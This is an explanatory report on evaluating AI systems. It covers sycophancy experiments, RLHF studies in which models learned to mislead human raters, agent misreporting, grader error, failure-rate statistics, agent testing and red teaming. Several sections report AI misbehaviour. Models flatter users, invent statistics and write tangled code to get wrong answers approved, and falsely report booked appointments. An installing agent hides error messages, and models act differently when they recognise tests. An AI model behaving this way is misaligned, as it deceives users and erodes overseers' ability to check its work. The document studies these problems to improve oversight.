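In two of the experiments, people imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI model set up to be sycophantic or not.

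After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1.0 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

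Yet people rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9 to 15% higher, and rated their likelihood of returning for more 13% higher. In the imagined disputes, where outsiders had already judged the person to be wrong, the better-rated advice also made people less likely to put things right, so anyone choosing an adviser by the ratings would have chosen the worse one.

The size of the harm is less certain. Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with one that disapproved of the user's actions, so some of the difference may be because criticism made people more willing to apologise. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare sycophantic with neutral AI, in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation,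 the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but they suggest that the contrast with a critical model makes the effect look larger. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so some of the people who felt less like apologising may have done nothing wrong.

It is also unclear how many participants noticed the flattery. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on Cheng's team, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. But participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A person can know that chatbots flatter people and still not recognise it when a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel.

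Asking people again after a few weeks can reveal problems that immediate ratings miss. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Users of the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. Over the three weeks, however, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. The ratings people gave after each conversation showed no sign of this difference. It is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

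The wording of the question also matters. In another of the team's studies, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% it would have received in an even split. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The result might have been different if people had been asked whose advice they would trust with a difficult decision.

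### How sycophantic current models are

Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on what researchers count. Cheng and colleagues counted how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 posts where Reddit readers had ruled against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The team also reports that models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans". Their chart shows a human baseline of 39% on everyday advice questions, so the 49% seems to mean percentage points. That would put the models' rate on those questions close to 90%.

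In a broader and more recent study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote 60 opening messages in which a user describes a decision and says which way they are leaning. They sent these to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The repairs that followed the GPT-4o affair may have removed the worst flattery, but they haven't made models even-handed.

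One-sided advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 standard problems in economics, such as how to divide money between investments. Some decided alone and some talked to an AI first. About 62% of the considerations the AI raised favoured the person's initial leaning. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, though they should have moved further apart if they had taken the advice at face value. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move further apart. Talking to the AI also made people somewhat more accurate on problems with a correct answer. This is probably because the other 38% contained information people hadn't thought of, and because people partly discounted the flattery.

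When the researchers instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the benefit disappeared. People's choices were about as far apart as if they had decided alone. They also rated this version less useful and less enjoyable.

This goes against the idea that approval will push models towards more and more flattery. Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the model's ordinary behaviour either. The studies are consistent if people reward agreement up to roughly the level that current models provide, but no further. People would then give lower ratings to an ordinary model if it became more even-handed, but wouldn't give higher ratings if it became much more sycophantic. The GPT-4o update is a reason not to rely on this, since OpenAI's trial users liked a version that the company found unacceptable within three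 days of releasing it.

### When raters cannot see the error

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that training can make errors harder for people to see. The team used two tasks where they could establish the correct answer independently. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

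The team trained models with RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, they recruited 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, they recruited 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

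After training, people approved the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The raters had become worse at telling right from wrong:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
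| Reading, from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, from passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. In the first row, they were also mistaken more often than if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

The more wrong answers raters accept, the weaker each approval is as evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and raters accept 80% of the correct ones. If they also accept 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being correct. If they accept 65% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 55%, hardly better than the 50% chance before rating.

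The raters worked carefully. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540). But training made the errors harder to spot. The untrained reading model sometimes made the obvious mistake of defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained model argued consistently and supported its wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that raters struggled to read, so they relied on running a few tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them.

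Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and the rewards came from ordinary sources, including Arena votes. When the team instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The percentages won't carry over to today's systems, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to find. The danger for the hospital is a letter that gives the wrong dose along with a fluent, invented explanation of why the doctor chose it.

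### When raters see only a report

Sometimes the rater has plenty of time but can't see what happened. This is increasingly common with AI agents, which carry out tasks out of sight and then report back.

Suppose a hospital tries out two agents that book follow-up appointments by contacting clinics. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time and reports its failures honestly. Agent B succeeds 70% of the time, but its reports look successful 95% of the time. For every 100 patients:

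| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment booked | 80 | 70 |
| Report looks successful | 80 | 95 |
| Report looks successful but there is no appointment | 0 | 25 |

A rater reads one report from each agent, prefers the one that looks successful, and chooses at random when both look the same. If the agents' results are independent, the rater prefers B in 57.5% of these comparisons. A rater who could also see the clinics' calendars would prefer A in 55% of them. Adding raters who see only the reports would make the hospital more certain of the wrong conclusion that B is better.

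Knowing that some successful-looking reports are false doesn't help raters much either if they don't know which agent wrote which report. Of the 175 reports that look successful, 150 (86%) are true, and every report of a failure is true. A sensible rater will therefore still prefer the successful-looking report, and training on these preferences will teach an agent to behave more like B.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general theory. In their model, a rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever outcome seems better according to that belief. RLHF then maximises how good the system's conduct looks. For any way of behaving,

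apparent score = true score + average overestimate − average underestimate

Training can select a behavior with a higher apparent score than the truly best behavior but a lower true score. By the equation, people must then overestimate it more than they would the best behavior, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, and B's false reports are an example. They call the second *overjustification*, where a system gives up real results to make sure people notice its successes. For example, an agent might send staff four pages of proof for every booking and make fewer bookings as a result.

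They prove that at least one of the two distortions must occur whenever training settles on a worse way of behaving for this reason. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Either distortion can occur without the system intending anything. In one of their examples, an agent installing software can redirect error messages so that they never reach the user's log. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the agent gets more reward for hiding the errors than for leaving them visible.

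A developer could try to correct for what raters couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where they knew exactly what the simulated rater believed. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. The corrected version found it in three simulations, once by luck. In the fourth, the comparisons didn't contain enough information to find it. Real developers also have to guess what raters believe, although Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the guess have little effect on the result when the comparisons are otherwise informative enough.

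A simpler remedy is to check some of the reports with the clinics. About 26% of B's successful-looking reports are false, so if the hospital phones the clinics about ten of these reports, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing appointment. Lang and colleagues mention the general idea of combining many cheap judgments based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on the full facts.

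### Helping raters check

Developers can help raters by giving them more time, better tools or another AI model that points out mistakes. Each of these can work under certain conditions, which the developer has to check.

People can answer Wen's reading questions when they have enough time. The answer key came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit. However, the reward in the first row of the table of Wen's results also came from people with no time limit, and the model trained on it still became better at misleading people who had three minutes. The team didn't test whether raters with more time would have caught the trained model's errors, so extra time during evaluation may still help a lot. It can't help with agent B, whose reports look the same however long someone studies them.

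A tool for checking answers helps raters little if it checks what training already rewarded. The programmers who rated answers in Wen's study could run the programs, but they typically wrote only a few simple tests, and the training reward had also come from simple tests. The full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, caught errors that the raters' tests missed. In one case, raters accepted a trained model's program that passed only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but often failed the first test that raters wrote.

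Another kind of tool looks inside the model for signs that it is producing something it represents as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried one that had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF. Similarly, the hospital's raters may catch the planted doses that staff invented but miss the assistant's own errors, so the hospital should include some real errors in the test.

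A second model can critique an answer by listing its possible faults, so that the rater only has to check them. Checking whether the record lists 5 mg or 50 mg is much easier than noticing an error unaided in a three-page letter.

The critic may be sycophantic too. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a statement of the user's opinion. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive with the opinion than without it in 94.7% of comparisons when the user had said "I really like" the work, and in only 2.2% when the user had said they really disliked it. Telling the model to be objective reduced the first figure to 65.2%, where 50% would mean no effect. A rater who says "this letter looks fine to me, can you check it?" is therefore likely to get a gentler check. The rater should ask for the critique before giving an opinion,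 or the software should hide that opinion from the critic.

Asking the original model whether it is sure is an even worse check. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which this question alone made ten models change 46% of their answers on classification tasks. The model's reply therefore gives the rater little evidence of which answer was right.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 letters, 50 give a wrong dose. Unaided raters find 25 of them. A critic flags 40 of the faulty letters but also 95 good ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct. If the raters look up every flagged dose, they will find 40 faults instead of 25. If they are too busy to check and trust the critic instead, they will reject 95 good letters. If they learn that most flags are false and start ignoring them, they may find fewer faults than they did without help.

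**Debate.** Two models can also argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. This may help if a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Wen's raters heard only one side. When the trained model supported a wrong answer with statistics that weren't in the passage, one rater agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. An opponent could have pointed out that they were missing from the passage, and the rater could have confirmed this in a few seconds.

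Debate depends on the judge being able to check the point in dispute. Two models arguing about a dose can both point to the medical record. But if they argue about whether a clinic confirmed an appointment, and the judge can't contact the clinic, the judge may believe the more persuasive model. Debate also can't expose an error that both models share, because neither will raise it.

Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on critiques, debate and similar help for raters had not tested that help on subtle, misleading errors. They named Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on critiques as an exception. Showing that help works on ordinary mistakes isn't enough, because RLHF can leave a model with fewer ordinary mistakes and more convincing ones. A useful test is to show raters the trained model's own errors, with and without help, and count how many they accept.

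In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice moved people away from their first inclination more when it contained more opposing arguments and more facts. This suggests why the critic's independence matters so much, since a critic that mostly supports what the rater already thinks would lose much of its value. The participants were making their own decisions rather than grading another model's work, so this still needs a direct test.

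When raters judge a model's answers with a critic's help and developers then train the model on those judgments, the critic becomes less useful for evaluating the model, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones the critic misses.

### What unaided feedback still gets right

Ordinary ratings are still useful. Before RLHF, Wen's raters rejected 59% of the wrong answers in the first reading set-up and 70% of the wrong programs, with only a few minutes for each. A developer with no other way to find errors would be foolish to discard such ratings.

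Lang and colleagues also start from a positive result, that enough comparisons can identify the best behaviour if raters see everything that matters and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Real raters aren't that consistent, but for some judgments they do see nearly everything that matters, such as when a patient judges whether a letter was confusing.

Complaints are often more informative than praise. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean that something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was watching when it decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update. But people also mark down answers they don't want to hear. If a patient gives a thumbs-down to a letter telling them not to drive for six weeks, a nurse should read the letter before anyone trains the assistant to stop giving that advice.

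## From ratings to a failure rate

Suppose a pharmacist checks 3,000 of the assistant's discharge letters against the medical records and finds nothing wrong. The hospital would like to conclude that next year's letters will be fine too. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on engineering methods for ordinary software to describe what that conclusion requires. The hospital has to define a failure, sample from real use, judge each sample, and then calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

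### Building the claim

A failure has to be defined before anyone starts reading. In Zhao's example, a customer-support assistant fails if it gives materially wrong billing advice, reveals private account details or falsely reports that it has solved the problem. The hospital would also have to decide whether referring a patient to a nurse is a failure, and whether to count letters or whole conversations. These choices can change the result a lot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish and any answer in which the model failed to refuse.

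The operational profile, which is the mix of requests the assistant meets in use, determines what to sample. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

failure rate = sum over all kinds of request of (share of use × chance of failure)

With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Kind of request | Share of use | Chance of failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a routine letter | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
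| Explain a change of medicines | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Advise on new symptoms | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| All requests | 100% | | 0.28% |

At a second hospital with sicker patients, the shares might be 65%, 30% and 5%. The same assistant would then fail 0.87% of the time, about three times as often as at the first hospital. This is why Zhao calls reliability user-specific. A test with equal numbers of each type of request would give a failure rate of 3.7%, which is too high for both hospitals.

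The pharmacist is the oracle. Zhao distinguishes the failure from the oracle's judgment of it, because an oracle can miss real failures and flag good outputs.

The last step is to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, since the rate in a sample rarely matches the true rate exactly. Zhao imagines a company that will accept its support assistant only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant yet, even though the true rate may well be below 2.5%.

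### Finding faults and measuring how often they matter

Testers often look for faults so that developers can fix them, and hard or suspicious cases are best for this. To estimate how often a system will fail, testers need cases that resemble ordinary use, which may reveal fewer new faults. Zhao compares the first kind of testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner gets wrong, and the second to a driving test.

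Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products shows why a count of faults is a poor guide to reliability. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

A tester who finds forty ways to make the discharge assistant fail has given its maker a useful list, but the hospital still doesn't know how often patients will run into those failures. Rare faults matter more when a system has many users. If a bug causes one failure per 5,000 years of running time on average, 10,000 copies of the program running all year will produce about two failures annually.

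### What a clean sample shows

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 3,000 clean letters, it gives an upper limit of about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would be clean less than 5% of the time.

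| Clean independent samples | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 |

For a hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 20 faulty letters, which it might tolerate. For a large chatbot company, the same test result is compatible with 100,000 failures a day. Establishing a much lower rate by hand takes a long time. If the pharmacist needs five minutes per letter, 3,000 letters take 250 hours and three million take well over a century of full-time work.

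Finding even one failure raises the number of samples needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems trained by reinforcement learning, calculates how many trial runs it takes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%: 45 if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

A sample with no failures may also be poor evidence that a new version is better than the old one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to show that a model's rate of harmful answers is 1 in 2,000 and not 1 in 1,000. The developer runs 520 prompts, the same number as in the public safety test AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. This would happen 77% of the time if the rate were 1 in 2,000 and 59% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 44% chance.

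The same clean result is strong evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, because it would be about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If the original failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure cannot double the odds that a developer has halved it.

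### When raters make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the pharmacist makes no mistakes. Real raters miss some faults, for instance because an answer is persuasive or they see only part of what happened, and they also flag some good outputs. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 letters are faulty, and that raters catch 60% of the faulty letters and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. They will flag 60 of the 100 faulty letters and 198 of the 9,900 good ones, so they will report a failure rate of 2.58%, and about 77% of their flags will be false.

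The hospital can correct the reported rate if it knows how often the raters make each kind of mistake:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (2.58 − 2) / (60 − 2) = 0.58/58, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is one of several recent papers that apply it to AI graders.

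The two error rates can't be estimated from the ratings being corrected. A reported rate of 2.58% could mean that raters make no mistakes and 2.58% of letters are faulty, or that no letters are faulty and raters wrongly flag 2.58% of them. The hospital therefore needs a calibration set, a separate batch of letters whose faults it already knows. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate.

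That interval can be very wide. Suppose the hospital gives its raters 1,000 letters known to be good, and they flag 20. The estimated false-flag rate is 2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The corrected failure rate is about 2.3% if the false-flag rate is 1.2%, and negative if it is 3.1%, so the data are compatible with no failures. A thousand calibration letters are too few here because false flags outnumber real failures among the flagged letters. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the catch rate is not much higher than the false-flag rate.

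The pharmacist could review all 258 flagged letters to find out which are faulty, but this would miss the 40 faulty letters among the 9,742 that nobody flagged. To estimate how many were missed, the pharmacist would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged letters.

Missed failures also weaken a clean sample. If raters catch 60% of failures, the bound from 3,000 clean letters rises from 0.1% to 0.1%/0.6, or about 0.17%, and getting back to 0.1% takes 5,000 letters. These raters would also flag about 60 of 3,000 good letters, so a sample counts as clean only if someone has checked every flag and found it false. The calculation assumes that raters are equally likely to catch every kind of failure. If they never notice missing warnings, a clean sample of any size puts no limit on how often warnings are missing.

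In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. The correction formula can't help here, because when there are no flags and no false flags, it gives a failure rate of zero however many defects the gate misses.

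The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge had noted suspected bugs in 125 of the 220 conversations in a larger batch, but the gate never used those notes. The defect rate won't generalise because the system and its human reviewers came from one company. The example is another reason to plant known failures before relying on a clean result.

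### Representative use, independence and version

Even with a perfect oracle, the bound applies only to the kind of use the sample represents. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were of the first kind, the user could expect about 87% of the answers to be correct, while a user with the opposite mix could expect about 59%.

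A developer with an existing product can sample its real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Graders count the undesirable answers to forecast how often the new model will produce them, and after release OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecast. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

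Realistic samples also help when a model can recognise a test and might behave better during one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the examples in some traditional evaluations.

The forecasts were less impressive for behaviours that hardly changed between models. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares them with a baseline that assumes each rate stays the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average. It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for how often the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured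 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which may be fixable.

The team also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't directly cover them. AI graders produced both the forecasts and the later measurements, so comparing the two would not reveal errors the graders made consistently.

**Independence.** The rule of three assumes that samples are independent. If the 3,000 letters consist of 100 versions for each of 30 patients, and a patient's record determines whether the assistant gets the letter wrong, the hospital has only 30 independent samples. The upper bound is then nearly 10%. Real cases usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Zhao says that shared users, shared source documents and earlier turns in a conversation can link one failure to another, and recommends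 recording them so that the analysis can account for them.

A result applies only to the version of the system that the hospital tested. For an AI service, that includes the model, its standing instructions, the documents it can look up and any filters on its answers. Zhao cites a 2023 study that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A supplier can change any of these parts without telling the hospital, so the hospital should ask which version it tested and what changes would require a new test.

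Fixing a fault changes the version too. If the pharmacist finds an error in letter 2,000 and the maker corrects the fault that caused it, the next 1,000 clean letters are evidence about the corrected assistant. The first 2,000 are still some evidence about it, but only if the correction was small and the hospital has reason to believe it introduced no new faults.

### From chat answers to agents

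Developers often test a model by asking it questions, then release it as part of an agent that sends emails or edits files. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the model's answers are poor evidence of how the agent will behave. They use "questionnaires" to mean tests in which a model is given a situation and asked what it would do or which action is right.

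They point to four differences between the two settings. The first is what the model receives. A questionnaire might tell the model that a company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent in that position might receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email that mentions an upgrade, and would have to notice for itself that the email mattered.

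Second, a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options, whereas an agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless. Third, an agent gets feedback from its actions and can change its approach over a long task. Fourth, the software around the model gives it memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how it processes information. The test is valid only if the model behaves the same way despite all four differences.

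Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite bears directly on human feedback. In one study, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when running as agents. In another, a misaligned model given standard RLHF behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Other evidence is less direct. For example, tools and planning make models more capable, which shows that agents can do different things but not that they are less safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and accept that questionnaires may be valid for risks that arise within a chat.

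Their argument is about questions put to models, but it also applies when people rate a model's chat answers. The hospital can learn very little from the pharmacist's 3,000 clean letters about an agent that uses the same model to book follow-up appointments. For the agent, one sample should be a whole booking, and the oracle has to check the agent's actions as well as its final message.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want developers to test agents in realistic settings where they have a real opportunity to misbehave, and to confirm that the test catches models already known to misbehave. Realism is difficult but may be achievable. OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees, with another AI model imitating the tools the agent used. Once that model had enough background information, a program that tried to tell simulated tasks from real ones did little better than guessing.

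### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Some systems have to fail far less often than once in a million uses. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses as its main example the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

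Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and the observer has no other information about it. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, then on one standard way of representing such ignorance,

chance of surviving another t hours = T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running without failure for the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance for the next 9,000. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but most systems of this kind still couldn't accumulate that many hours before release.

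Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They accept that some systems achieve extreme reliability, such as telephone exchanges with only minutes of downtime a year, but they argue that nobody can know this from feasible testing before the system has had a great deal of use.

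Engineers usually know something about how a system's developer built it and how similar systems performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but calculate that it adds little. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer who began with no knowledge of the method should give the next system a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes that is 92%, far below the confidence a critical system needs. The new system may also differ from the old ones in some important way.

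A backup can lower the reliability the software needs. If the assistant gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and a separate check misses one error in 100, a wrong dose should reach a patient only once in every 100,000 doses, provided the two fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. An unusual prescription might cause both the assistant and the check to fail.

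Computers have since become much cheaper, and a company can now generate three million chatbot answers for testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 reassessment of their own work, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing allows far more testing, but note that doubts about the oracle then matter more. An AI grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms in three million answers, and someone would have to check them all. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a single numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

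**Importance sampling** makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, samples answers from it, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose harmful answers to some question have a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 10 in the unsafe version, and each is 1,000 times less likely in the original. About 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, which gives 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would usually contain no harmful ones.

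The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the failures that the original can produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few such failures in the sample can get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable. If the sample contains none, the estimate will be too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a related method, which searches for inputs likely to trigger a failure, often finds none for the rarest failures and gives an estimate of zero.

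**Extrapolation.** A test can also record how close each request came to producing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be above zero even when no test answer has shown the behaviour. They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the set of requests gets larger, and used this to predict how high they would be in sets too large to test.

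Their method fits a straight line to −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst of 100,000 requests will have a probability of about 13%. (The team fits the line to the ten highest probabilities, not to two points.)

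Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast misuse risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but probably not to certify that a system meets a strict limit. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low.

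The forecasts assume that later requests will be like the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when people change how they use a model or when attackers adapt to its answers. Their largest extrapolations were about a thousandfold. They expect the method to work for larger ones but did not check this.

### Why a low failure rate isn't safety

Zhao treats safety as a separate claim from reliability. A single failure rate counts an outdated clinic phone number the same as advice to stop taking a needed medicine, so the hospital should set a separate limit for severe failures. Severe failures usually make up a small share of all failures and need a stricter limit, so the hospital needs many more clean samples to show that the assistant meets it.

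A failure rate for ordinary use is also weak evidence of how often attackers will succeed, because they choose their requests and can keep trying. If each attempt to extract another patient's record has a 0.1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it. Zhao therefore wants a separate security argument based on adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

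A system can harm people who don't use it. An agent might get a patient an earlier appointment by cancelling someone else's. The calendar would show the booking, the agent's report would be true, and the patient would probably give it five stars. Unless the hospital's definition of failure covers harm to other patients, the hospital would count the booking as a success when calculating the agent's failure rate.

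## Red teaming, field tests, controlled trials and user reports

People can help evaluate a system without saying which outputs they prefer. They can attack it, use it as they would at home, do a task with or without it while someone measures the results, or report what it did to them. For example, a patient whose appointment the booking agent cancelled would never have rated the agent, but could phone the hospital to complain. A tester might have found the fault earlier by asking for an appointment on a day when the clinic was full.

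### What red teaming can show

If a red-team tester gets the discharge assistant to print another patient's test results, and someone confirms that the results are real, the hospital knows that the assistant can leak records. One transcript is enough to prove it, however many ordinary conversations have gone well.

A red-team transcript doesn't show how often leaks will happen. A tester who succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts has a success rate of 25%, but that figure depends on the tester's skill and choice of attacks.

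A red team that finds nothing proves much less. A few hundred attempts can miss a rare failure. If the assistant leaks records only when someone writes in Portuguese and no tester does, the team will miss the problem however long it works. A clean result is better evidence if the testers are skilled, have plenty of time and record what they tried, so that other people can see what they left out.

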